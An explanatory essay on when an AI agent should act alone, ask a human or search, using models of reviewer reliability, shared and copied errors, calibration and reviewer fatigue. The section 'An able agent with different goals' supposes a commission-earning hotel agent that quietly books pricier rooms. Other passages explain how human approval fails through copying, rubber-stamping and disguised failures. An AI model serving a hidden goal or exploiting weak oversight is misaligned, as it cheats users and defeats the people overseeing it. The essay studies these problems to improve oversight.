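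Reliability also varies from person to person, even among experts. In *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), 12 people with teaching experience scored the same 12 teaching videos on a five-point scale. Each person's average distance from the group's consensus was between 0.58 and 1.00 points. This is a rough measure of skill, because there were only 12 raters and the consensus came from their own scores. Still, a cost-minimising agent that assumed the same r for everyone would ask the weakest reviewers too often and the strongest too rarely.

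How reliably a human catches bad actions also depends on what they are shown. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or reject actions proposed by an agent. Half the actions broke the user's instructions, for example by sending an auditor raw invoice data when the user had allowed only totals. People who saw a short description of the action rejected 45% of the forbidden actions and 8% of the permitted ones. People who saw the user's original instruction, the exact action and a statement of its combined effect rejected 76% of the forbidden actions and 14% of the permitted ones. The fuller screen also raised the median decision time from 16 to 33 seconds.

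The better screen depends on how doubtful the agent is. Suppose the short screen costs $2 of the user's time and the fuller one $4.07, in proportion to the time each takes, with L at $50 and M at $20. The agent should then act alone when its error probability is below about 0.15, use the short screen between 0.15 and 0.20, and use the fuller one between 0.20 and about 0.45. Above that, dropping the action is cheaper. With 20 people per screen, the underlying rates are too uncertain to fix these boundaries precisely.

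More information can also make a reviewer less independent. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions that went to humans because an AI model had low confidence on them. Showing people the model's outputs raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the model was right and by 5.3 points when it was wrong, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. In a study of fact-checking, *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) found that showing people only an AI assistant's search results and the evidence it had gathered helped when the assistant's judgment was right and did no harm when it was wrong. An agent may therefore get a more independent check if it shows the reviewer what it found but not its conclusion.

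Reviewers' confidence is not enough to establish how reliable they are. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tested an interface that helped people find an agent's errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. Approval logs are no better, because a careful reviewer of a good agent can leave the same record as someone who approves everything. Measuring d and f requires an independent check of which actions were right. Lonkar recommends tracking how often reviewers accept the machine's errors and how often they change its correct outputs. Dong and colleagues planted errors in an AI judge's scores to see whether the experts would notice.

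For many decisions, though, a rough estimate of the human's reliability is enough. By the basic rule, a human is worth asking if their residual error is below e − c/L. For the $50 room and a $2 question, the chance of error after the user answers must be below 6% if the agent's doubt is 10%, but only below 26% if the doubt is 30%. Chatrath and colleagues calculate a similar break-even figure for each system at the 76% target. Claude Sonnet 5's policy would meet the target if reviewers resolved 67.7% of their cases correctly, while GPT-5.6-Luna's would need 89.0%. GLM-5.2's policy sends only 10.9% of cases to review, so it would miss the target even with perfect reviewers.

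## What if the human and the agent make the same mistakes?

Suppose an agent is wrong in 20% of cases and its user in 10%. The user can correct more of the agent's mistakes when the two are wrong about different cases. A date written as 03/04 might mislead both, while a client's odd use of "next Friday" might mislead only the agent.

Error correlation, written ρ, measures this overlap. Score each case 1 if the agent is wrong and 0 if it is right, do the same for the human, and ρ is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the two lists. It is 0 if the two err independently and positive if they tend to err together. Rearranging the definition gives the chance that both are wrong:

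er + ρ√(e(1 − e)r(1 − r))

Here r is the human's own error rate, which is also the error rate that remains if the agent adopts the human's answer. With e = 0.2 and r = 0.1, the formula becomes 0.02 + 0.12ρ. If the errors are independent, both are wrong in 2 cases out of 100, so the human has the right answer for 18 of the agent's 20 mistakes, or 90%. At a correlation of 0.5, both are wrong in 8 cases, and the human has the right answer for 12 of the 20, or 60%.

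### Why the correlation can cancel out

Losing a third of the corrections looks like a good reason to ask less. For an agent that always asks and adopts the answer, it makes no difference:

| Error correlation | Both wrong | Only the agent wrong | Only the human wrong | Fall in error rate from asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 18% | 8% | 10 points |
| 0.5 | 8% | 12% | 2% | 10 points |
| 0.67 (the maximum here) | 10% | 10% | 0% | 10 points |

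To see why, let B be the chance that both are wrong. Asking repairs the cases where only the agent is wrong, which have probability e − B. It spoils the cases where only the human is wrong, which have probability r − B. The net gain is

(e − B) − (r − B) = e − r,

and B drops out. A human who shares more of the agent's mistakes repairs fewer wrong answers but also spoils fewer right ones. With $50 at stake and a $2 question, asking is worth 0.10 × $50 − $2 = $3 per case at any correlation.

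For the same reason, independent errors don't make a weak human worth asking. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) compares a pair of fine-tuned language models with the majority vote of 48 experts on 89 management research pitches. The models and the experts were both wrong on the same 22.5% of pitches, close to the 21.7% expected if their errors were independent. But the models were wrong on 37% overall and the experts on 58%, so always following the experts would have raised the error rate by 21 points.

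### Asking only about the hard cases

The cases an agent asks about may be hard for the human too. Suppose the human's chance of error on a case is a + be, where e is the agent's chance of error on that case. The slope b measures how far the human shares the agent's difficulties. Asking then pays when e > a + be + c/L, and if b is below 1 this becomes

e > (a + c/L)/(1 − b).

Pathak and Krishna's robot fits this formula with a = 0.05 and b = 0.15, though not because the human shared its difficulties.

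In the earlier example of 100 hotel bookings, 70 have an error probability of 0.01, 20 have 0.10 and 10 have 0.30. With a = 0.01 and b = 0.6, the user is wrong about 1.6% of the clear bookings, 7% of the moderately doubtful ones and 19% of the most doubtful ones. For a $50 room and a $2 question, the threshold is 0.05/0.4 = 0.125, so the agent should ask about 10 bookings. The user is wrong about 4.4% of all the bookings. If those mistakes were spread evenly across the bookings, the threshold would be 0.084 and the agent should ask about 30.

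The threshold rises quickly as b approaches 1. At b = 0.9 it is 0.5, which rules out every question in this workload. Above b = 0.95 it exceeds 1, so asking is never justified, however uncertain the agent is.

The error correlation is a poor indicator of this. In the example with b = 0.6, ρ is only about 0.10 if the human and agent err independently within each group of bookings. The effect depends on whether the human makes more mistakes in the cases where the agent is less sure. The agent asks about either all or none of the cases it finds equally doubtful, so any further overlap in errors among those cases cancels out as before.

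Few studies measure b directly, but several compare what is hard for people with what is hard for language models. *HUME* (2025) found a moderate correlation of 0.52 between human and model performance across 19 combinations of task and language. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) found that human measures of difficulty, such as expert ratings, mostly had little or no relation to how hard a question was for models. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) found that short answers that human graders disagree on are not reliably harder for language models to grade. These results suggest that b is often well below 1, but they are indirect evidence because a difficulty rating is not an error rate and *HUME* compares whole tasks, not single cases.

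### When the human can only veto

Correlation also matters when the human approves or rejects a proposed action. Suppose there are two possible answers and the human objects whenever their own differs from the agent's. A veto then prevents a loss of L in the cases where only the agent is wrong, and causes a loss of M, the cost of blocking a right action, where only the human is wrong. Before subtracting the price of the question, asking is worth

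(e − B)L − (r − B)M = eL − rM − B(L − M).

If M equals L, B again has no effect on the value of approval. If a needless block costs much less than a mistake, each shared error costs nearly the full stakes. With L at $5,000, M at $20 and the same error rates of 20% and 10%, raising the correlation from 0 to 0.5 lowers the value of approval from $898 to $600. Shared errors therefore reduce the value of approval most when its main purpose is to prevent rare disasters.

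### What agreement is worth

An agent can also combine the human's judgment with its own, for example by acting when they agree and investigating further when they don't. With two possible answers and independent errors, the human and the agent in the opening example agree in 74% of cases, and 2.7% of those agreed answers are wrong. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, they agree in 86% of cases, and 9.3% of the agreed answers are wrong. The human alone is wrong 10% of the time, so in this case the agreed answers are only slightly more reliable than the human's answers alone.

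Robert Clemen and Robert Winkler published the classical analysis of dependent sources in 1985. Wang (2026), in *Recursive Organization Improvement*, gives the formula behind it for numerical estimates. If n estimates have errors of equal variance σ², and each pair of errors has correlation ρ, the variance of their average is σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]. Averaging m independent estimates would give σ²/m. Setting the two equal shows that the n sources are worth

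n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, two sources are worth 1.33 independent ones and ten are worth 1.82. However many there are, they never reach 1/ρ, which is 2.

This limit makes it harder to replace the human with more models. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) had 15 models make rough numerical estimates and found a correlation of 0.59 between the errors of different models. By the formula, the 15 models are equivalent to about 1.6 independent ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more correlated among accurate models and among models from the same developer, so using better models may not help.

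Unanimity can be especially misleading. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulates 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time. If they err independently, all 14 are wrong in about one in 20 million cases. With a correlation of 0.5 between the hidden variables that determine their answers, this rises to about 1.5% of cases.

When agents make the same mistakes as each other, a human can be worth including despite being less accurate. Wang simulates review teams in which humans are right 80% of the time and agents 90%, and a human judgment costs four times as much as an agent's. When the agents' errors are independent, the best team within the budget has one agent propose an answer and six others review it blind, with no human. When the agents always err together, the best team has a human propose an answer, one agent review it, and a second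 human settle any disagreement.

### Treating agreement as independent confirmation

People who combine their own view with an AI's may overlook what the two have in common. Economists call this correlation neglect. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, model it by letting a human and an AI draw on the same pool of clues about an unknown quantity. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the human already has. Each side's precision, which is one divided by the variance of its error, rises with the number of clues it holds. A human who neglects the overlap weights the two views as if they shared no clues, and has an expected squared error of

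1/T + 2λτ_A/T².

Here τ_A is the AI's precision, and T is the sum of the precisions of the AI, the human and the background knowledge they start from. The second term is the penalty for overlap.

Suppose the human's information and the background knowledge each have a precision of 1, so the human's expected squared error is 0.50 without help. The human then hears from an AI with a precision of 0.5 and an overlap of 0.7, meaning that the human already has 70% of the AI's clues. The error rises to 0.512 if the human ignores the overlap and falls to 0.486 if the human allows for it. In this model, whenever the human already has more than half of the AI's clues and ignores the overlap, a sufficiently weak AI makes the human's estimate less accurate. An agent that includes its own view when it asks a question could have the same effect.

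Kong, Lyu and colleagues later compared a version of their model with data from an experiment, in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026). People answered multiple-choice questions, saw the answer of GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8b, and could then revise their own. The data ruled out complete neglect of the overlap but couldn't show how much of it people took into account. The clearer failing was that people gave the AI's evidence only about a quarter of the weight it deserved. Accuracy rose from 61% to 82% with help, but people using GPT-4o were right 85% of the time, compared with 88% for GPT-4o alone.

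The measured overlap was small, at 0.07 for GPT-4o and 0.13 for Llama. It was about 0.20 in mathematics, 0.04 in physics and close to zero in moral reasoning. At this level of trust, people who ignored the overlap completely would do worse only if it exceeded about 0.86, so double counting was not a practical danger here.

But a low overlap doesn't guarantee a low error correlation. In the model, the correlation between the two sides' evidence is λ times the square root of the ratio of the AI's capability to the human's. So if the AI is much more capable than the human, the correlation can be substantial even when the overlap is small.

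### How often people and models fail together

How often a person and a model give the same answer is a poor measure of shared error. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) points out that two observers who are each right 95% of the time will agree in 90.5% of cases even if they answer independently. A useful measure has to subtract the agreement expected from accuracy alone, as ρ does.

*Can You Trust What You See?* (Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef, 2026) provides one of the most direct measurements of whether people and AI models make the same mistakes. The researchers asked 136 people and four models whether photographs of the kind used as evidence in civil disputes, such as pictures of damaged goods and dented cars, were real or AI-generated. The correlation between people's correctness and a model's was 0.26 to 0.34, depending on the model. Between one model and another it was 0.66 to 0.84, although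 the models came from three developers.

Even the lower correlation makes people noticeably worse at correcting the models. Most models and most people were wrong on 15.2% of images, and on another 18.8% most models were wrong but most people were right. Ignoring ties, most people were therefore right on about 55% of the images that most models got wrong, compared with about 74% if their errors were independent.

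The people and the models also failed in different ways. The models missed many of the fakes but never called a real photograph fake, while people made both kinds of mistake. One fake showed burnt toast beside freshly diced tomatoes. All four models confidently called it real, but a participant rejected it because nobody would serve burnt food with good tomatoes. A human with this kind of everyday knowledge can be useful to an agent even if they aren't very accurate overall.

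Other tasks show more overlap. On the visual grouping task in *More Accurate, Less Human*, the correlation between a model's correctness and the share of people who got the same item right was 0.53 for SigLIP and 0.81 for Claude Opus 4.6. These figures average over ten observers, which smooths out individual slips, so the correlation with any one person would be lower. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) found that people and language models make similar mistakes in everyday reasoning. In 15 of 22 combinations of question type and format, one model's answers matched individual people's about as closely as people's answers matched each other's.

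*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) found a strong sign that people tended to be wrong on the same cases as the AI, even when they hadn't seen its answer. The paper used ten datasets with over 41,000 human decisions, on subjects such as skin cancer, deepfakes and fake hotel reviews. When the AI was wrong and one person judging without its advice had disagreed with it, a second person who also judged without the advice rejected the AI's wrong answer only 47% of the time.

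### Shared mistakes and copied ones

A human can also repeat the agent's mistake by copying it. Wang shows that the two causes can look identical in the record. Suppose one agent proposes answers and another reviews them, and each is wrong 10% of the time. If they share the same error 80% of the time and otherwise err independently, the reviewer approves 82% of the wrong proposals. If their own errors are independent but the reviewer copies the proposal 80% of the time, it also approves 82% of the wrong proposals.

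Hiding the proposal until the reviewer has answered distinguishes copying from shared error. The reviewer's answer then matches 10% of the wrong proposals if the cause was copying, and 82% if it was shared error. In a larger simulated team with three reviewers, raising the chance of copying from zero to 80% increased unanimous approval of wrong proposals from 10.1% to 59.6%. Wang's copying reviewers are agents, but the same test would work with a human.

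Unlike shared error, copying reduces the benefit of asking even for an agent that always asks. Suppose a human who sees the agent's proposal copies it with probability k and otherwise gives the answer they would have given anyway. Their chance of error becomes ke + (1 − k)r, so the gain from asking shrinks from e − r to (1 − k)(e − r). The asking threshold becomes

r + c/((1 − k)L).

Copying therefore raises the threshold, just as a more expensive question would. For the $50 room, with r = 0.02 and a $2 question, a 50% chance of copying makes the question count as if it cost $4 and raises the threshold from 0.06 to 0.10. If the human only rubber-stamps, k = 1 and no question is worth asking.

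Some people often copy an AI's answer. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. If the images were equally hard in both conditions, the difference between the two rates estimates k, which is about 0.60 for inexperienced radiologists and 0.37 for very experienced ones. The first ten suggestions were correct, which probably encouraged trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

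AI advice can also make people less willing to admit doubt. In an experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), access to AI advice lowered accuracy by about 18 percentage points but made people more confident and less likely to withhold an answer. An agent that relied on users to say when they were unsure would therefore get fewer warnings when their answers were worse.

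*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* found no such effect in a real-world trial. It compared the clinical notes of doctors who had a chatbot's assessment with those of doctors who did not, and a classifier could barely tell the two sets apart. This is evidence against wholesale copying in ordinary practice. However, the assessments contained no planted errors, so the trial doesn't show how the doctors would have responded to a wrong one.

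People copy an AI's answers less if they commit to their own first, but they may then also ignore good advice. In *Supporting Researcher Control in AI-Assisted Social Media Analysis* (2026), people who had already labelled posts changed only about 16% of their labels after seeing the AI's, and about half of their final labels still differed from the AI's. In Berger and colleagues' datasets, people who had disagreed with a wrong AI answer kept their own 80% of the time, but when the AI was right and they were wrong, they switched only 34% of the time.

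Berger and colleagues therefore recommend collecting the human's and the AI's answers separately, accepting them if they agree, and asking a second person to decide if they don't. This was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than showing people the AI's advice. It also takes a lot of human work, because it needs one human judgment in every case and a second in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset.

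*Bias in the Loop* (2025), an experiment with 2,784 people, found that requiring reviewers to correct the AI errors they flagged made them accept more wrong suggestions. Someone who has to type the right date after rejecting a wrong one has a small reason to accept the wrong one, because accepting it is less work.

The hotel agent can avoid much of the copying by asking "Which Friday do you mean?" instead of "Shall I book the 14th?" The open question takes the user more effort, but by the formula it is the better choice if its extra cost is less than k(e − r)L. For the doubtful booking, with k = 0.5 (a 50% chance of copying), e = 0.10, r = 0.02 and L = $50, that limit is $2.

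## Should a more competent agent ask less?

A more competent agent should ask less if the work and the human stay the same, because it is less likely to err and the threshold for asking, r + c/L, does not change.

Suppose an upgrade halves the error probabilities in the 100 hotel bookings, from 0.01, 0.10 and 0.30 to 0.005, 0.05 and 0.15. The threshold stays at 0.06, so the agent asks about only 10 bookings instead of 30, and the expected cost falls from $125 to $97.50.

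A rise in average accuracy does not by itself justify asking less. If the upgrade only lowers the error rate on the clear bookings, from 0.01 to 0.001, the agent should still ask about the other 30. Reviewers may also check less carefully as the agent improves.

### Accuracy and self-knowledge

Two agents can both be right 90% of the time but have their errors distributed differently. Suppose one has a 10% chance of error on every case, while the other has a 1% chance on four-fifths of its cases and a 46% chance on the rest. Both are calibrated, the stakes are $50 and the human's residual error is 2%. If a question costs $2, an agent should ask when its chance of error is above 6%. If a question costs $6.50, that threshold rises to 15%.

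| Per 100 cases | Same risk everywhere | Risk of 1% or 46% |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold 0.06: questions | 100 | 20 |
| Threshold 0.06: expected cost | $300 | $100 |
| Threshold 0.15: questions | 0 | 20 |
| Threshold 0.15: expected cost | $500 | $190 |

The agent with uneven risk asks the same 20 questions at either threshold, while the agent with the same risk everywhere switches from always asking to never asking. At the lower threshold, an agent with even risk would have to be 98% accurate to match the uneven agent's cost of $100.

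The two agents could make the same mistakes and differ only in self-knowledge, which is how well an agent can tell where it is likely to be wrong. Shaikh recommends measuring self-knowledge with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. The even agent scores 0.090 and the uneven one 0.058. Expected calibration error is zero for both.

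Accuracy and self-knowledge do not always go together in real models. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) measured self-knowledge as the share of the uncertainty about whether an answer was right that the model's confidence removed. Among four small open models answering trivia questions, this share was 30% for the least accurate model and 15% for the most accurate. On a second set of questions, accuracy and self-knowledge were unrelated. The models with more self-knowledge gained more accuracy by withholding their least confident answers, but four models are too few to establish a general pattern.

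Larger models show a similar split. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) compares two models on a test of factual knowledge that lets them decline to answer. GPT-6 Astra was right on 63% of the questions and Gemini 4 Argon on 50%. Of the questions they did not get right, Astra answered 51% wrongly and Argon 15%, and they left the rest unanswered or partly answered. Their overall scores were almost equal, at 43 and 42.

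That score adds as much for a right answer as it subtracts for a wrong one, so guessing raises the expected score whenever confidence is above 50%. The hotel agent needs 94% confidence to act without asking. If each unanswered or partly answered question went to the hotel user, with the same $50 stakes and $2 fee, Astra would cost about $1,000 per 100 questions. Argon, the less accurate model, would cost about $500, even though it would ask more than twice as often.

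Newer models still differ widely in their rate of wrong guesses. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a harder version of the test, puts Argon's rate at 4%. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, which was second to Claude Fable 5.2 in accuracy.

When a model improves, its judgments of what it can answer may also not reflect the improvement. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, asked 20 models whether they could answer questions from six benchmarks and compared the predictions with the results. On factual questions, the models largely agreed about which were hard and differed mainly in how readily they said yes. When one model said it could answer a question and another said it couldn't, their predictions gave almost no information about which would do better, beyond their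 overall difference in accuracy. Predictions were more informative in mathematics only because some models tried to solve the problem before judging whether they could. An upgraded agent may therefore keep asking about questions that are hard for language models in general, including ones it can now answer.

Training a model to predict its own accuracy helps mainly on questions close to its training data. Yax and Palminteri (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten open models to do this. The models' predictions tracked accuracy on those questions, but on others they tracked only how consistent the model's answers were. An agent that misreads "next Friday" the same way every time would look confident by that measure.

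### What overconfidence does

An agent that underestimates every error probability by a constant amount behaves as if its threshold were that much higher. The effect depends on how close the cases' error probabilities are to the threshold. With a bias of 0.05 and a threshold of 0.06, the even agent estimates a 5% chance of error in every case and stops asking, so its cost rises from $300 to $500. The uneven agent estimates 41% for its hard cases and still asks about all of them. It could underestimate its risk by almost 40 percentage points without changing any decisions, but if it overestimated its risk by more than five points, it would ask about everything.

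A falling ask rate therefore doesn't show whether an agent has improved or become overconfident. In the hotel example, halving the error probabilities cut the number of questions from 30 to 10 and the expected cost from $125 to $97.50. If the original agent instead became overconfident by 0.10, it would also ask only 10 questions, but its expected cost would rise to $165.

The worst errors look exactly like successes. Shaikh simulated a small model that hands its task to a larger one when its estimated chance of success drops too low. He then gave some of the tasks it would fail the same warning signs as tasks it would complete. When 30% of failures were disguised, the share of tasks handed over fell from 47% to 37%, and accuracy from 95.2% to 85.7%. Any threshold that handed over the disguised failures would also hand over the real successes that look the same.

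### Users hand better agents harder tasks

As an agent becomes more competent, it makes fewer errors on a fixed set of tasks, but people also start giving it longer tasks. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues studied the use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in the first half of 2026. They found a nearly tenfold rise in the share of individual users who gave it at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours.

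Longer tasks contain more decisions. An agent that consults its user on 30% of the decisions in a ten-step task asks three questions. If an upgrade lowers that share to 10%, but users start giving the agent hundred-step tasks, it asks ten questions per task. Its user may feel that it has become more dependent, even though it handles a larger share of the decisions alone.

The stakes can rise too, because an early wrong choice can spoil hours of later work. If L rises from $50 to $200, the hotel threshold falls to 0.03, and the upgraded agent should again ask in 30 cases out of 100. The Decoder reports, based on data from Anthropic, that Claude Code asks more than twice as often on the most demanding tasks as on easier ones. An increase is expected if harder tasks bring more doubt, higher stakes or both.

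### Skill does not reveal unstated preferences

Part of an agent's chance of error comes from not knowing what the user wants. Suppose the hotel agent's 10% chance of error is made up of an 8% chance that the user means the other Friday and about a 2% chance of a mistake while booking. An agent that never made booking mistakes would still have an 8% chance of error, which is above the 6% threshold, so it should still ask.

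Greater skill can reduce doubt about what the user means if it helps the agent find clues, such as a train ticket in the user's email. But a more skilled agent can also notice ambiguities that a weaker one misses. For example, it will ask which date the user means by "next Friday", while an agent that doesn't realize the phrase has two meanings would just book.

Humans keep an advantage in knowing their own preferences. An agent may become better than its user at comparing cancellation terms, but the user will probably still know best which day they want to travel. As agents improve, a growing share of the questions worth asking should therefore be about what the user wants.

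### An able agent with different goals

An agent may know what its user wants and still pursue a different goal. Suppose the hotel agent earns a commission from one chain and books its rooms even when they cost more. It has no doubt about the date or the price, so it estimates that e is close to zero and has no reason to ask, and making it more competent does not change this.

In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Chari and colleagues (2026) analyse when a person should leave decisions to an AI agent, assuming that each maximises expected value according to their own beliefs and values. The person should leave it every possible decision only if she expects that, after learning what the agent believes and wants, whenever she would prefer one action to another, the agent would too. An agent that never needs to ask would have to meet this condition.

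One of their examples shows how different goals can outweigh the benefit of better information. A box holds −5, 3 or 8, with equal probability, and Alice can open it and get that amount or leave it shut and get nothing. Opening it gives her 2 on average. Before choosing for her, Bob learns one amount that is not in the box. If he shared her goals, he would open it unless he had ruled out the 8, and she would get 2.33 on average. But Bob values opening the box either 4 more or 3 less than she does, with equal probability. In the first case he always opens it, and in the second he opens it only when he has ruled out the −5, so Alice gets 1.92 on average. His information raises her average by 0.33, but his different goals lower it by 0.42, so she should choose for herself.

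Alice would benefit here if Bob were more able, because his goals are still fairly close to hers. If he could see exactly what was in the box, he would never open it when it held −5, and she would get at least 3.17 on average. If Bob wants her to lose, making him more able hurts her. With his partial information, he would open the box only after ruling out the 8, and she would lose 0.33 on average. With full information, he would open it only when it held −5, and she would lose 1.67 on average.

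A user can still be better off letting a misaligned agent make a limited range of decisions without asking, as Herrmann and colleagues also conclude. If the commission adds $1 to the price of a room and a question costs $2, the user is better off letting the agent book without asking. For a conference that needs 40 rooms, the commission adds $40, and the user should want to be asked. The agent has no reason to ask, so the user has to decide in advance which bookings need approval.

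Ability also affects an agent's reach, Herrmann and colleagues' term for which decisions it faces. In another of their examples, Alice and Bob have the same beliefs and goals, but Alice has access to three boxes and Bob to five. The average payoff is 0.67 over her boxes and 1.9 over his, so she gains by delegating. Greater reach can also let an agent with different goals do more damage.

### Looking for the answer instead

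So far the agent could only act or ask, but the date may be in the user's calendar. Suppose a search costs s and finds the right answer with probability q, and that the agent would otherwise ask. Searching first costs s + (1 − q)(c + rL) on average, because the agent still has to ask if the search fails. This is cheaper than asking at once when

s < q(c + rL).

For the hotel agent, c + rL is $3, so a search with a 30% chance of finding the date is worth up to 90 cents.

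Wang and colleagues model an agent that can search repeatedly. Let p be the probability that the answer is in the records at all, and α the probability that one search finds it if it is there. After k failed searches, the probability that the next one succeeds is

q(k) = pα(1 − α)^k / (1 − p + p(1 − α)^k).

The numerator is the chance that the records contain the answer, that k searches missed it and that the next one finds it. The denominator is the chance of k failures, whether or not the records contain the answer. With p = 0.6 and α = 0.5, the first search has a 30% chance of success. The chance falls to 21% after one failure, 8% after three and 2% after five, because each failure makes it more likely that the records don't contain the answer.

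An agent with nothing else to do should therefore search until a certain number of failures and then ask. Wang and colleagues work out this number for a case in which a search costs 0.1, each period of delay costs 1, answering takes 1 of the human's time, and the human is available half the time. It depends on the fee for notifying the human:

| Notification fee | Failed searches before asking |
|---|---|
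| up to 1.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 |
| 8 | 3 |
| 60 | 6 |

After asking, the agent should keep searching while the human is away until five searches have failed, and withdraw the question if it finds the answer. This limit is the same whatever the fee, because the agent has already incurred the fee by asking, and a successful search saves only the human's answering time and the wait. When the fee is 60, an agent that has not yet asked searches a sixth time before doing so, because success would still avoid the fee.

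A more competent agent has a higher α, but it still can't find an answer that isn't in the records. With p = 0.6, even an agent that never misses anything must ask in 40% of cases. It can ask after a single failed search, because it would have found the answer if the records contained it.

Having other work to do can make it better for an agent to ask before it searches. Suppose one search settles whether the records hold the answer, the chance that they do is 50%, the notification fee is 1, and the other costs are as before. An agent with no other work should search first and ask only if the search fails, so the human answers half the time. An agent with one period of other work should ask at once. If the human is available, the answer arrives while the agent works. If not, the agent searches and withdraws the question if the search succeeds. The human then answers 75% of the time. The second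 agent knows as much as the first, but asks more because it can do other work while it waits.

### One human, many agents

More than 10% of Codex users manage at least three agents at once at some point each week, according to Johnston and colleagues. When several agents share a human, a question from one can delay the answers the others need.

Suppose two agents are waiting for answers that only the human can give, and neither has other work. The human should answer the more urgent question first, because whichever comes second waits longer. In Wang and colleagues' model, sharing the human adds a penalty equal to the less urgent task's penalty per period of delay, divided by the probability that the human is available in a period. If the two tasks have delay penalties of 4 and 1 per period, and the human is available half the time, sharing adds a penalty of 1/0.5 = 2.

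It is harder to choose the order in which a human should answer agents' questions when the agents can also search for the answers themselves. In one of the paper's examples, task A is urgent, but its answer is probably in the records, while task B is less urgent and its answer probably isn't. If these are the only two tasks, it is slightly better for the human to answer A first. If there is a third task whose answer only the human has, the human should answer B first, because agent A will probably find its own answer and the human can then get to the third task sooner. Therefore, giving each task a fixed priority score cannot produce the right order in every case.

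Agents that share a human but don't coordinate ask too much and search too little, because they ignore that a successful search leaves the human more time for the other agents. Wang and colleagues tested this by having GPT-6.1 Sol agents each choose a supplier without knowing the latest acceptable delivery date. The human was available in a quarter of the periods, and each search cost 1.5 and had a 24% chance of success. Such a search isn't worthwhile for a single agent, so uncoordinated agents never searched and asked four questions per set of four tasks. Agents following a coordinated policy made 3.6 searches and asked 3.0 questions per set. Their costs were 11% lower on average, but there were only ten sets of tasks and the result varied greatly between them. When the human was always available and searches cost the same, the two policies did equally well. In simulations, the saving from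 coordination grew from 2.3% with four tasks to 12.1% with 48.

Their agents never act on a guess, and every answer is correct, so the model compares asking with searching but not with acting. In the act-or-ask rule, the delay to other agents adds to c. If a question to the hotel user holds up two other agents at a cost of $1.50 each, c rises from $2 to $5 and the threshold rises from 0.06 to 0.12. The agent should then handle the 20 moderately doubtful bookings itself, even though it is no better at booking hotels than before.

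## Can asking too often make the answers worse?

So far we have assumed that the human is equally reliable however often the agent asks. But someone who gets fifty requests a day may read each one less carefully than someone who gets five. In *Habituation at the Gate* (2026), people who repeatedly reviewed code from AI agents approved more of it as they gained experience. If frequent requests do make people less careful, each one also makes the answers to the others less reliable.

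### The full price of a question

Suppose an agent asks its user to approve the riskiest share a of its actions and takes the rest without asking. The user's catch rate is now d(a), which falls as the ask rate a rises. To keep the algebra short, assume the user never rejects a right action.

Let E(a) be the chance that an action picked at random is both wrong and among those the agent asks about. Compared with never asking, the agent saves on average

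d(a)E(a)L − ca

per action. Write |d′(a)| for the speed at which the catch rate falls. One more question, about an action with error probability e, is worthwhile only if

d(a)eL > c + |d′(a)|E(a)L.

The left-hand side is what the question saves. On the right are the user's time and the errors that the user now misses in all the other requests. Dividing by d(a)L gives the new threshold:

e > c/(d(a)L) + |d′(a)|E(a)/d(a).

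The first term is the earlier threshold for approval, and the second is the attention that the question takes from the others.

As an example, let the error probabilities be spread evenly from 0 to 0.1, and let the catch rate be 0.9(1 − 0.8a). The riskiest share a of the actions then contains a share 2a − a² of all the errors, and the user catches a share

0.9(1 − 0.8a)(2a − a²).

| Ask rate | Share of errors the user sees | Catch rate | Share of errors caught |
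|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 44% | 72% | 31.5% |
| 50% | 75% | 54% | 40.5% |
| 75% | 94% | 36% | 33.8% |
| 100% | 100% | 18% | 18% |

If questions have no direct cost, the best ask rate is exactly 50%, which puts the threshold for asking at 0.05. Without the attention effect, the threshold would be zero. Asking about every action catches no more errors than asking about the riskiest 12%. With $50 at stake in each action, a question at the best ask rate still costs $1.35 in errors that the user misses elsewhere (0.72 × 0.0375 × $50).

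An agent that asks for information, such as a date, has the same problem if the residual error r rises with the ask rate. Its threshold becomes

r(a) + c/L + ar′(a),

where r′(a) is the speed of the rise. In the earlier set of 100 hotel bookings, let r be 0.02 + 0.1a. Asking about only the 10 most doubtful bookings leads to a total cost of $170, and so does asking about all 20 moderately doubtful ones as well. The agent does best to ask about the 10 and half of the 20, at a cost of $165, even though those 20 are equally doubtful.

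### Higher stakes for one action or for all

When actions have different stakes, the agent can compare each one with the same total loss from asking a question, P. This is c plus the expected loss from less careful answers to other questions. Asking about an action with stakes L is worthwhile if e is above P/(d(a)L).

In the approval example, every action has $50 at stake and a question costs $2. The best ask rate is 24%. At that rate, the full price of a question is $2.76 and the threshold is 0.076. If the stakes of one action rise to $500, its threshold falls to 0.0076, because a single action hardly affects the full price.

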